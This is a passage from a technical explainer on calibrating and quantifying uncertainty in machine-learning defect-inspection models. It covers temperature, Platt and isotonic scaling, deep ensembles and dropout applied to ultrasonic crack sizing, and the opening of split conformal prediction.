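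A calibrated score can be useless. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) gives the example of a model that always returns 0.5 on a data set with equal numbers of both classes. It is right half the time, so its calibration is perfect, but it cannot distinguish one scan from another. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) saw the same effect in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, which compared 21 models on tabular data. A dummy model that returned the overall class frequencies for every input had the best average rank on a measure related to ECE.

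For this reason, researchers usually report a second figure, such as the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a flaw and the truth, counted as 1 for a flaw and 0 for none, so a model also scores better if it can tell flawed scans from sound ones. A Brier score also has to be compared with those of other models. If one scan in a hundred contains a flaw, a dummy model that always returns 0.01 has a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks very good on its own but not beside the score of a real model.

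ECE also measures calibration only on the scans in the test set. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) treats a low ECE as evidence that aleatoric uncertainty is well calibrated, assuming that epistemic uncertainty is low for those samples. If the test set contained no tall, narrow echoes, testing would not show that two equally good models disagree about them.

### Temperature, Platt and isotonic methods

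Developers can correct a model's scores after training without changing its weights. They run the model on a calibration set of labelled scans kept out of training, and fit a function that converts the original scores into calibrated ones.

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same positive number T before softmax:

pₖ = exp(fₖ/T) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ/T)

With two classes and a gap of 4 between the raw scores, the confidence is 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 2. A T above 1 lowers the confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, on the calibration set. In the example with an ECE of 0.042, the best T is about 1.55 if there are two classes. It lowers the confidence of 0.99 to 0.951 and that of 0.70 to 0.633, which reduces the ECE to about 0.004. *Data-efficient U-Net for Segmentation of Carbide Microstructures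 in SEM Images* (2025) reports a stronger correction, with a T of 1.87, for a network that outlined carbide particles in microscope images of steel.

Dividing all of a scan's raw scores by the same positive number, T, keeps them in the same order, so the top class and the accuracy do not change. With three or more classes, however, the ranking of scans by confidence can change. A scan with raw scores of 3, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.91, and one with 2, 0 and −10 has 0.88. At T = 2, the first falls to 0.69 and the second to 0.73. A team that sends its least confident scans to an analyst might therefore send different ones after calibration.

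Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced around 2000, fits two numbers, a and b. In the version that Megahed and Chen (2026), in *Beyond CLIP*, used for factory inspection, the probability of a defect s becomes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·logit(s)))), where logit(s) = log(s/(1 − s))

The number b stretches or shrinks the scores, as 1/T does, while a shifts them all towards "defect" or "no defect". Temperature scaling leaves a two-class score of 0.5 at 0.5, so it cannot correct a model that leans towards one class. Platt scaling can, but the shift may move some scans' scores across the 0.5 threshold and change their labels.

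Isotonic regression fits the steps that best match the calibration data, without assuming a formula. It requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Suppose six calibration scans, in order of rising score, contain no flaw, no flaw, a flaw, no flaw, a flaw and a flaw. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so the method averages them. The six probabilities become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

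Isotonic regression is weak on small data sets. Two clean scans can produce a flaw probability of exactly zero, and a single flaw with that score in later use would make the log loss infinite. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) warns that isotonic regression can overfit small calibration sets, while Platt scaling needs less data but is biased if the true relationship does not follow its curve. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) suggests at least 200 calibration cases for isotonic regression. For inspection, the number of flaws among those cases probably matters more than the total, since 200 scans with two flaws would contain very little information about high scores.

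| Method | What it fits | Can it change a two-class label? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | No |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | A rising series of steps | Yes |

Calibration does not always help. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that Platt scaling improved the log loss in only 49.8% of their tests, and isotonic regression made it slightly worse on average. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve than Platt scaling, improved the log loss in 67.1%. The strongest models seldom benefited. Holding back data for calibration left less for training, which may have caused part of the harm. The tests used tables of data rather than images, so the results apply most directly to inspection models that use a few measurements of the echo.

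Whether calibration changes decisions depends on how a company uses the scores. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compared two rules for accepting a model's answers. The first used a threshold set to accept the most confident 80% of clean development images. Platt scaling, a calibration method, changed none of this rule's decisions because it kept the images in the same order of confidence. The second used a fixed threshold of 0.9, and the same scaling reduced the error rate among accepted altered images in one data set from 7.9% to 5.4%.

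### From overconfident to underconfident models

In 2017, Guo and colleagues showed that the accurate image networks of the time were badly overconfident, and that temperature scaling corrected much of the problem. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that uncertainty methods that were well calibrated on familiar images often lost that calibration as the images changed. *Complex-Valued Unitary Representations as Classification Heads for Improved Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reviews this work and adds that calibration depends in complex ways on the architecture, the training procedure and the data set.

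Not all newer models are overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared older and newer networks on ImageNet photographs and found that the newer ones were more accurate but tended to be underconfident. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the transformer, so the newer model was then slightly better calibrated.

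When the researchers added blur, noise and other damage to the photographs, the ECE of the newer models fell even as they made more mistakes. Damage tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which brings the two closer together in an underconfident model. For the same reason, calibration that raises an underconfident model's confidence on clean images can make it overconfident on damaged ones. Temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, another newer model, by 0.018 at the second-highest level of damage and by 0.034 at the highest.

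The results on medical images are probably a better guide to inspection, because these data sets, like those in inspection, have few classes, limited data and standardised recording. After Hekler and colleagues retrained the models on such images, the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers on all four data sets. In a test with damaged images of skin lesions, calibration error again rose with classification error, even for the newer models. Temperature scaling was among the most reliable corrections, but all the methods helped less on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and retinal scans than on skin images.

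*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, still describes overconfidence as the usual error. When models that combine images and text state their confidence in words, the figure is often far too high. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), several types of these models had an ECE above 0.25 in most of the settings tested. Letting a model reason before it answers can also make its softmax scores less well calibrated. In one case in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), the ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. A company therefore can't assume that its model is overconfident or underconfident without measuring it.

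### Tests on defect classifiers

Few developers of inspection models measure calibration. Lee (2025) notes in *Few-Shot Adaptation of Foundation Vision Models for PCB Defect Inspection* that calibration analyses remain rare in research on circuit boards.

Lee, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Confidence and Interpretability of a CNN-Based Wafer Defect Classification Model*, trained a network to sort maps of failed chips on silicon wafers into six defect classes. Some classes were much rarer than others, so the researchers gave errors on rare classes more weight in the loss. This raised accuracy from 93.9% to 97.8%, but also raised the ECE from 0.036 to 0.073. The ECE probably rose because the weighting treats rare classes as if they were common, which inflates their scores. Temperature scaling then reduced the ECE to 0.021 without changing the accuracy, and the largest gap between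 confidence and accuracy in any bin fell from 0.209 to 0.068.

Megahed and Chen tested models that need only a few example images. Jev and Clef-Flash choose between answers the user describes in words, and return a probability for each answer. Each model had two reference images per class, while CLIP had 50 (10 for the pans). The table lists accuracy, then ECE, both after Platt scaling.

| Inspection task (test images) | Jev | Clef-Flash | CLIP |
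|---|---|---|---|
| Metal pans (78) | 100% / 0.205 | 88.5% / 0.249 | 64.1% / 0.290 |
| 3D printing (200) | 75.0% / 0.134 | 71.0% / 0.091 | 71.5% / 0.180 |
| Textiles (200) | 96.5% / 0.080 | 84.0% / 0.064 | 97.5% / 0.080 |
| Pipe staples (100) | 94.0% / 0.108 | 99.0% / 0.108 | 57.0% / 0.118 |
| Microstructure (450) | 90.2% / 0.059 | 86.7% / 0.078 | 93.3% / 0.119 |

Platt scaling improved the Brier score in 13 of these 15 cases, but most of the remaining errors are large. Accuracy is also a poor guide to calibration. Jev classified every pan correctly, but its probabilities were 0.205 away from 0 or 1 on average, so it was heavily underconfident.

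Calibration can make a classifier worse, as it did for CLIP on pans. Before Platt scaling, CLIP classified 91.0% of the pans correctly and ranked almost every defective pan above every good one. Only ten images per class were available for calibration, and these also served as references. The fitted curve moved most defective pans below the 0.5 threshold, so CLIP detected just 28% of them. In eight of ten tests with Jev and Clef-Flash, isotonic regression gave a lower ECE than Platt scaling, but in some of them its log loss was much higher, which would happen if a few scores were close to 0 or 1 and wrong.

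Small test sets make such figures unreliable. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira et al., 2026) reports ECEs from 0.09 to 0.27 for classifiers that sort print defects on electric shavers into three types, but the test set had only 24 real images. If a perfectly calibrated model's 24 predictions fell into three bins of eight, each with a confidence of 0.8, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.12 on average. The lowest reported figures may therefore reflect good calibration or luck. In an easier task with two types of defect, one model had an ECE of 0.0005 after classifying all 16 test images correctly. However, a model that is right only 83% of the time would classify all 16 correctly in about one of every twenty such tests.

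None of these tests used ultrasonic scans of welds, and Sun and colleagues' results can't fill the gap without the scores behind the labels.

### When the parts change

A score is calibrated for a particular mix of scans. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 to many scans of plain metal, where it is right 95% of the time, and to half as many scans from inside welds, where it is right 50% of the time. Its average accuracy on these scans is (2 × 95% + 50%)/3, or 80%, so the score is calibrated. If the next job consists only of welds, the model will be right on only 50% of the scans it scores 0.8, even though neither the model nor the welds have changed.

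A change in how often flaws occur has a similar effect. Researchers call this label shift or prior shift when only the proportions of flawed and clean scans change, and each kind looks the same as before. In Sun and colleagues' training plate, 406 of 694 images showed a flaw. Suppose an image scores 0.90 and that score is well calibrated for this mix, so the odds of a flaw are 9 to 1. The odds before looking at the image were 406 to 288, or 1.41 to 1, so the image raised them by a factor of 6.4. In a weld where one image in a hundred shows a flaw, the starting odds are 1 to 99. The same image raises them to 0.064 to 1, a probability of about 6%.

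This calculation can also correct the scores if the new flaw rate is known and nothing else has changed. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), a paper on loans, considers a change in the overall rate as only one possible cause of lost calibration and tests whether the data fit that explanation. Inspection teams need the same caution because a new weld often changes both the flaw rate and the appearance of the echoes.

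Equipment settings can also undo a correction. In the simple model without offsets, a gain that is 6 dB too high doubles every raw score, which cancels a temperature of 2 and returns the confidence to its uncorrected value. No fixed temperature can prevent this, because it divides every scan's raw scores by the same number, whether or not the scan is familiar.

Studies of fetal ultrasound have measured how much calibration worsens when the data change. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies, of which only 19 reported calibration figures. The median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08 on data from the same source as the training data, and 0.17 after a change such as a scanner from another manufacturer, a different stage of pregnancy or added noise. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE by a median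 of 56% in the studies that used it.

The obvious remedy is to recalibrate on parts like those in service. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), which describes a classifier for surface defects, says that different factories may need to recalibrate on their own representative data. Its evidence for a confidence threshold is weak because the model made only two errors in the test, both with a confidence below 0.60.

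Calibration needs a lot of labeled data. With 100 independent calls at a confidence of 0.95, a team can measure how often such calls are correct to within about 4 percentage points. Measuring it to within 1 point takes over 1,800 calls. Mockups with known flaws can supply the labels, but they usually contain far more flaws than a weld in service, so the team has to correct for the flaw rate before reading the scores as probabilities.

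## What does disagreement between several models reveal?

A team can directly test whether an equally good model would have given a different answer by training several models and comparing their results. For the tall, narrow echo described earlier, the height model and the width model would disagree, showing that the training data did not determine the answer.

Practical methods average over a limited number of networks instead of all possible ones, and they differ mainly in how they obtain them.

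### Where the networks come from

A deep ensemble is a set of M networks with the same design, trained on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different random order, so the networks end up with different weights. They tend to agree on scans like those in the training set, because training pushed them all towards the same answers there, but they can differ more on other scans. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed using these ensembles to measure uncertainty, with five networks as the default.

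If network m predicts a crack depth μₘ, the ensemble's prediction μ and its spread s are

μ = (1/M) Σₘ μₘ

s = √[(1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ)²]

For five networks that predict 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 mm, the mean is 3.0 mm and the spread is 0.14 mm.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got worse results when they trained each network on a different random sample of the data than when they trained every network on the full set. A sample drawn with replacement, and as large as the original set, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually improve with more data.

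Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout reduces overfitting by setting the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero at each training step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on. The software runs the same scan through the network T times, with different units switched off each time, and calculates the mean and spread of the T answers. The full formula also adds a constant variance for measurement noise. When they extended a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide far beyond the training data, the ordinary network predicted an absurd value without any warning. The prediction was still absurd with dropout left on, but it had a wide spread.

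The size of that spread depends partly on a setting. Suppose the last layer adds up ten features, each of which contributes 0.5 mm to a predicted depth of 5 mm. The software switches off each feature with probability p and enlarges the others by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average at 5 mm. The standard deviation of the answers is then

√[10 × 0.5² × p/(1 − p)]

The stated uncertainty is 0.53 mm at a dropout rate of p = 0.1 and 1.04 mm at p = 0.3, so a developer could nearly double it without changing the training data. In practice the effect is less direct, because retraining at the new rate would also change the weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues similarly object that any sensible approximation to the Bayesian answer has to depend on the data. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), each of a network's 25 dropout layers learns its own rate during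 training, so the developer doesn't have to choose it.

Learning the dropout rate may not be enough to make the uncertainty estimates reliable. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) compared dropout with Gaussian processes. Both were expected to become less certain away from the data, but the dropout spread was more uniform across the input space and varied with the random seed.

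Bayesian neural networks replace each weight with a probability distribution, often a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, a widely used way to learn these distributions. For each prediction, the software draws a full set of weights at random from the distributions, runs the scan through the network, and repeats this with new draws. This method follows the Bayesian formula more closely than the others do, but it doubles the number of parameters, and Gal and Ghahramani say these networks also take longer to train.

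### Separating noise from disagreement

The spread covers only the differences between networks. To include measurement noise, developers can make each network return a variance σ² along with its depth μ, and train it with the loss

(log σ²)/2 + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

where y is the true depth. If the depth is wrong by 1 mm, the loss is 10.9 for a stated σ of 0.2 mm, 0.5 for 1 mm and 1.6 for 5 mm. Training therefore penalises a σ that is too small or too large.

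The total variance of the ensemble is the average of the stated variances plus the square of the spread:

σ²(total) = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + s²

If each of the five networks above predicts a σ of 0.2 mm, the total variance is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06 mm², and the total standard deviation is 0.24 mm. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), written for optical pulse sensors, treats the average predicted variance as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance between networks as epistemic. On a small test problem, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the spread between networks alone measured uncertainty less well than a method that included learned variances.

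Classifiers need a different formula because they return probabilities. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used entropy, which measures how undecided a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

With two classes, the entropy is 0 bits if one class has a probability of 1, and 1 bit if both have 0.5. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the networks' separate entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference:

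H(average of pₘ) − average of H(pₘ)

The table applies this to pairs of models.

| Flaw probabilities from two models | Averaged prediction | Total (bits) | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

An inspector who saw only the average of 0.50 could not tell the first three cases apart. When both models give 0.50, the scan itself is probably ambiguous, and another scan from a different direction might help. When they give 0.99 and 0.01, the models have learned different rules, and labelled examples of this kind of scan would help decide between them.

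Depeweg and colleagues showed why separating disagreement from noise matters when a team chooses which data to collect. They trained a Bayesian neural network on 750 points that were plentiful in three places and scarce in between, with noise that varied along the range. Disagreement was highest where data were scarce, so it correctly indicated where new points would be most useful. Total uncertainty did not, because it also included the noise.

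In the last row of the table, both models give 0.99, so their disagreement is zero whether they are right or wrong. A single network also has zero disagreement by definition, as Thuy and Benoit (2024) point out in *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles*. A value of zero is therefore not always reassuring.

### Sizing cracks with 60 networks

Pyle and colleagues ran an early and unusually careful test of these methods in ultrasonic inspection. *Application of machine learning to ultrasonic nondestructive evaluation* (Pyle, 2023) gives the fullest account.

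The intended use is inspecting oil pipelines with a device that travels inside the pipe at about 2 metres per second. At that speed, each group of sensors has time to send only about three pulses at each position. The network estimates how deep a crack goes into the wall from the resulting images.

Real cracks of known depth are expensive to make, so Pyle trained the networks on 14,343 sets of simulated images and tested them on 1,269 sets from real measurements. The real images came from fewer than 30 manufactured defects, so the test had fewer independent cases than image sets. A single network had a typical (root mean square) error of 0.095 mm on simulated images and 0.63 mm on real ones. Most of the error on real images therefore came from differences between the simulation and reality, which are a source of epistemic uncertainty. When the networks also estimated measurement noise, it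 made up only about 3% of the total, so Pyle left it out and used only the spread of the networks' predictions.

Pyle stopped adding networks to the ensemble at 60, when one more changed the average uncertainty by only about 0.001 mm. One version of the ensemble had two design changes, described below. For dropout, a single network processed each scan 200 times.

| Method | Typical depth error, real scans | Correlation of spread and error, simulated | Correlation of spread and error, real |
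|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.673 mm | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Ensemble of 60 | 0.592 mm | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Ensemble of 60, modified | 0.583 mm | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Pyle obtained these correlations by sorting the scans into narrow bins by spread, calculating the standard deviation of the errors in each bin, and measuring how closely these values followed a straight line. Errors for individual cracks vary a lot within a bin, so even a correlation of 0.98 does not mean that the spread predicts each error that well. The correlations also leave out the 10% of scans with the largest spreads, where both ensembles underestimated the error on real scans the most.

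Even below that limit, the spread on real scans was much smaller than the actual error for all three methods. Before quoting the spread as an error in millimetres, a team would need to rescale it using real cracks of known depth. Without such cracks, the ensembles could still rank scans by reliability, which may be the more useful result.

Two other methods did badly. Networks with distributions over their weights were unstable in training and either predicted the training-set average for every crack or made errors of about 40% of the true size. A network that ended in a Gaussian process produced uncertainties with no relation to its errors on real scans. Pyle notes that both need a lot of tuning, so better versions may exist.

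### Keeping unfamiliar scans apart

The study also tested whether the spread rises for defects outside the training set. The networks had learned only from surface-breaking cracks. The unfamiliar data were 76 sets of images: 28 of drilled holes, 28 of simulated cracks buried in the wall, and 20 of defect-free metal.

An ensemble can fail here if its networks give unfamiliar scans the same internal features as familiar ones, the problem known as feature collapse. The modified ensemble counters this by limiting how much the network f can change the distance between two inputs:

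K₁‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K₂‖x₁ − x₂‖

Spectral normalisation enforces the upper limit. During training, the software estimates each layer's spectral norm, which is the most that the layer can stretch any difference between inputs, and rescales the layer's weights to bring the norm to a chosen value. Pyle used 1.2, the smallest value that did not reduce accuracy. Four layers can then enlarge a difference by a factor of at most 1.2⁴, or about 2. Without the limit, four layers that each tripled the difference could enlarge it 81-fold.

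Residual connections help with the lower limit by adding the input of a group of layers to the group's output. If the layers give two different scans the same values, adding the inputs back can keep the scans distinct. This network shrinks the image between layers, so the connection has to shrink its copy of the input too, and some detail may still be lost.

These changes had little effect on the depth errors but improved detection of unfamiliar defects. Excluding the 5 mm cracks discussed below, the modified ensemble gave 60% of the unfamiliar cases a larger spread than 90% of the ordinary real scans. With dropout, nearly all the unfamiliar cases stayed below the 90th percentile of the simulated scans.

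Still, about 30 of the 76 cases (40%) fell below the limit, which was set so that 10% of ordinary scans lay above it. Among the unfamiliar defects, a small drilled hole near the far wall had the lowest spread. Its images looked much like those of a surface crack, so the network would report a crack depth for it, and the low spread would give little warning of the error.

The modified ensemble would also better suit a team without real test data, which might set its rejection limit at the 90th percentile of the spread on simulated scans. The plain ensemble's spreads on simulated and real scans barely overlapped, so this limit would reject almost every real scan. The modified ensemble's spreads overlapped well, and almost all unfamiliar cases and errors above 1 mm lay beyond the limit. However, that limit must be lower than the one that caught only 60%, so it would also reject more than a tenth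 of ordinary real scans.

### When all the networks share an error

The method's main weakness appeared with the 5 mm cracks, where every network underestimated the size. The networks had all learned from the same simulation, which assumed that the receiving sensors were far enough from each crack to allow a simplified calculation of the echo. The required distance grows with the size of the crack, and the sensors were too close to the 5 mm cracks, so real images of these cracks differed noticeably from the simulated ones.

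The prediction of network m can be written as

μₘ = y + b + dₘ

where y is the true depth, b is the error that all the networks share, and dₘ is the individual deviation, which averages zero across the ensemble. The spread uses only μₘ − μ, and b cancels from that difference. Suppose a crack is 5.0 mm deep and five networks predict 3.7, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3 mm. The mean is 4.0 mm and the spread 0.2 mm, so the error is five times the spread.

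More networks would not solve this, because they only bring the ensemble's mean closer to the average of all the networks that the team could have trained on those data. In this example, that average is itself 1 mm too small. The mean's standard error is about s/√M, where s is the spread and M is the number of networks, so it is 0.026 mm for 60 networks with a spread of 0.2 mm.

In Pyle's test, the modified ensemble gave the 5 mm cracks a higher average uncertainty than 92% of the other real scans, so an analyst would have had a reason to look again. But the uncertainty was still low compared with the error. Widening every interval by the same factor would allow for larger errors, but the estimates would still be centred on depths that are too small. Undersizing is more dangerous than oversizing because a crack that should fail the fracture calculation may pass it.

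A better approximation to the Bayesian average might not help either. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warn that if the assumed models are wrong, even the exact average is not guaranteed to be robust when the data in use differ from the training data.

The more promising remedies add other information. Elsewhere in the thesis, Pyle reduced sizing errors by including a few real scans in training, and suggests that such methods, or more varied networks, could also improve the uncertainty estimates. Training half the networks on a different simulation would probably reveal errors peculiar to one simulation, but not errors from an assumption common to both.

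### How many networks are enough?

*Self and domain awareness for machine learning in NDE and SHM*, by Fakih and colleagues at the University of Bristol, describes a procedure for choosing an ensemble. Developers first decide how large an error the inspection can tolerate, then choose the design and number of networks to meet that limit.

The example task is to estimate the average remaining thickness of a corroded wall from one A-scan. The data are 12,415 simulated cases that differ in thickness and in the height and spacing of the surface roughness. The error limit is 0.15 mm for walls between 5 and 16 mm thick.

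Fakih and colleagues trained 4,000 networks, 250 for each of 16 designs. Increasing the design's size at first reduced both the error and the variation between networks. Beyond a certain size, errors jumped and the networks performed quite differently on two test sets that should have been equivalent. The researchers chose the best design below that size, which had two convolutional layers and filters 91 samples long. Because this variation depends on the design as well as the data, a rejection limit chosen for one design may not suit another.

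It took at least 14 networks to bring the average error below 0.15 mm. The error stopped falling at 50 to 100 networks and never approached zero, because the training data and the difficulty of the task limited how low it could go.

An average error just below the limit does not keep every error within it. If the errors are normally distributed with a root mean square of 0.15 mm, about a third of them exceed 0.15 mm. Fourteen networks may also be too few to measure the spread well. For normally distributed predictions, the standard error of the spread is roughly

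s/√[2(M − 1)]

The standard error of the estimated spread is 35% of the spread with five networks, 20% with 14 and 9% with 60. With 14 networks, the estimate could easily be 0.08 or 0.12 mm when the true spread is 0.10 mm.

That uncertainty matters for the rejection limit of 0.1 mm, which Fakih and colleagues set by eye. The limit worked for cases far outside the training range, where the spread and the error were both much larger. Cases just outside the range are harder to judge from the plots. The researchers also propose multiplying the spread by a constant, fitted on validation data, to estimate the error, and they call for a sounder way to choose the limit.

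The most important limitation is that the training and test cases both came from simulation, so the test could not reveal the kind of mismatch with real measurements that affected Pyle's 5 mm cracks.

The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* suggests a more empirical way to choose the number of models. A team tests ensembles of increasing size, up to the largest that is practical, and keeps the one with the most reliable uncertainties. It should choose the size using data kept out of the final test, or the reported reliability will be too high.

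### Results for classifiers

Thuy and Benoit tested ensembles on synthetic images of industrial parts. They trained networks to recognise five types of part, then mixed 1,500 test images of those parts with 3,000 images of ten other types. None of the five labels was correct for the unfamiliar parts, so accepting every prediction of an eight-network ensemble would give an accuracy of about 33%.

Accepting only the predictions with low total uncertainty raised accuracy to 45% for a single network and 65% for the ensemble. The ensemble did better because its networks disagreed much more on the unfamiliar parts. But about a third of its most certain predictions were still wrong. Two-thirds of the test images were unfamiliar, far more than an inspection should normally encounter, so the share of wrong answers would be lower in use.

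In magnetic flux leakage inspection, a magnet magnetises the steel and a sensor measures the field that escapes near a defect. Li's 2023 thesis used a network with dropout to sort defects into three sizes, starting from 540 real images. The main disturbance was lift-off, the gap between the sensor and the steel. On new data, the average error rate was 25% at a lift-off of 1 mm, 30% at 2 mm and 42% at 3 mm.

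The aleatoric uncertainty doubled from 0.04 to 0.08 as the lift-off increased, and was about four times the epistemic uncertainty. Li concludes that the model's own contribution is negligible, which seems too strong. The estimate used ten dropout passes, and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that dropout often underestimates epistemic uncertainty. The 25% error rate at the smallest gap also suggests that the network may have had more to learn. The thesis compares the network with a "deep ensemble", but this is a random forest (a collection of decision trees), so the comparison is not evidence about ensembles of neural networks.

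Pyle found nearly the opposite balance, with noise making up only 3% of the total. Clean signals and simulated training images could explain much of this difference. The true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties of a scan are unknown, so neither split can be checked directly.

*An Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Defect Detection in Casting Products* (2021) reports that most wrong classifications of cast metal parts appeared to have high uncertainty. Its ensembles used features extracted by pre-trained image networks. If those features omitted a sign of a defect, every network that used them would miss it, which is another way for the networks in an ensemble to share an error.

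### Computing cost and cheaper substitutes

A deep ensemble of M networks needs M times the training, running time and memory of one network. For small networks this is often practical. Pyle's networks had 842,000 parameters each, and a single consumer graphics card trained all 60 in about six hours. In use, the whole ensemble took about 8 milliseconds per set of images. With a network of 138 million parameters, training could take several weeks.

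Dropout takes less training than an ensemble but does not necessarily run faster. Pyle's dropout version needed 200 passes per scan, while the ensemble needed 60. Fewer passes may be enough, since *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found little benefit beyond 20 to 30 when networks outlined objects in images. It also reports that a five-network ensemble took about four times as long to run as a dropout model, so which method is faster depends on the implementation. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* reports that developers can sometimes apply dropout to a network they have already trained, which helps a company that cannot retrain its model.

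Thuy and Benoit compared three cheaper kinds of ensemble. A snapshot ensemble saves the weights of one network at several points in training, and raises the learning rate after each save to push the network towards a different solution. A batch ensemble gives its members a shared weight matrix W and adjusts it for member i with two short lists of numbers, rᵢ and sᵢ:

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying the matrices entry by entry. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W has a million weights, but each member adds only 2,000 numbers. A batch ensemble of eight members therefore needs 1.016 million weights for that layer, compared with eight million for eight separate networks.

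The remaining type, a multi-input ensemble, is a single network trained to classify several images at once, with a separate output for each. In use, the software feeds it copies of the same image and compares the classifications.

The costs in the table are multiples of those for a single network.

| Method (members) | Accuracy on familiar parts | Training time | Running time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
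| Single network | 97.72% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble (8) | 98.53% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Snapshot ensemble (8) | 97.15% | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Batch ensemble (8) | 98.65% | 1.85 | about 1.5 | about 1.1 |
| Multi-input ensemble (3) | 96.63% | 1.5 | about 1.15 | about 1 |

The batch ensemble matched the deep ensemble in accuracy and in its disagreement on unfamiliar parts, while using a fraction of the computing resources. The snapshot ensemble's uncertainty also rose on those parts, but mostly because its members' individual predictions were uncertain rather than because they disagreed. Pyle likewise found snapshot ensembles much worse than deep ensembles for crack sizing, probably because their members are too similar. The batch ensemble seems to offer the best balance between performance and computing resources, but the test used a small network on synthetic images 32 pixels square, and ultrasonic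 scans are harder to analyse.

Some alternatives to an ensemble use only one network. *An Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Model for Reliable Detection* uses SNGP, the method based on distances between features, to find defects in steel wire ropes from magnetic flux leakage signals. Test-time augmentation runs the network on slightly altered copies of the same input, such as a B-scan shifted by a few rows, and measures how much the answers vary. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* describes it as complementary to dropout, because it tests sensitivity to the input instead of uncertainty about the weights. Test-time augmentation would not expose a simulation error like the one behind the 5 mm cracks if the network undersized every altered copy by the same amount.

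## Which methods give an error bound that can be proved?

Conformal prediction and the uncertainty wrapper both give error bounds that can be proved. They measure the model's mistakes on labelled cases kept out of training and don't need access to its internal workings. Conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a set of labels, or an interval, that contains the truth at a chosen rate. The wrapper keeps the single answer and adds an upper limit on the chance that it is wrong. An ensemble can rank scans by reliability, but there is no proof that the true crack depth lies within two or three spreads of its prediction.

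### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a frozen model and n labelled cases that played no part in training. These cases form the calibration set. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe an algorithm that takes four steps once the model is trained:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when label y fits scan x badly. For a classifier this can be 1 − p, where p is the model's confidence in that label.
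2. Calculate the score of every calibration case with its true label.
3. Choose an error rate a and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The limit q is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.
4. For a new scan, report every label whose score is no higher than q.

With n = 99 and a = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so q is the 95th score. If q is 0.70, the set includes every label with a confidence of at least 0.30. A scan with confidences of 0.85 for "flaw" and 0.15 for "non-flaw" gets only "flaw", and a scan with 0.60 and 0.40 gets both labels.

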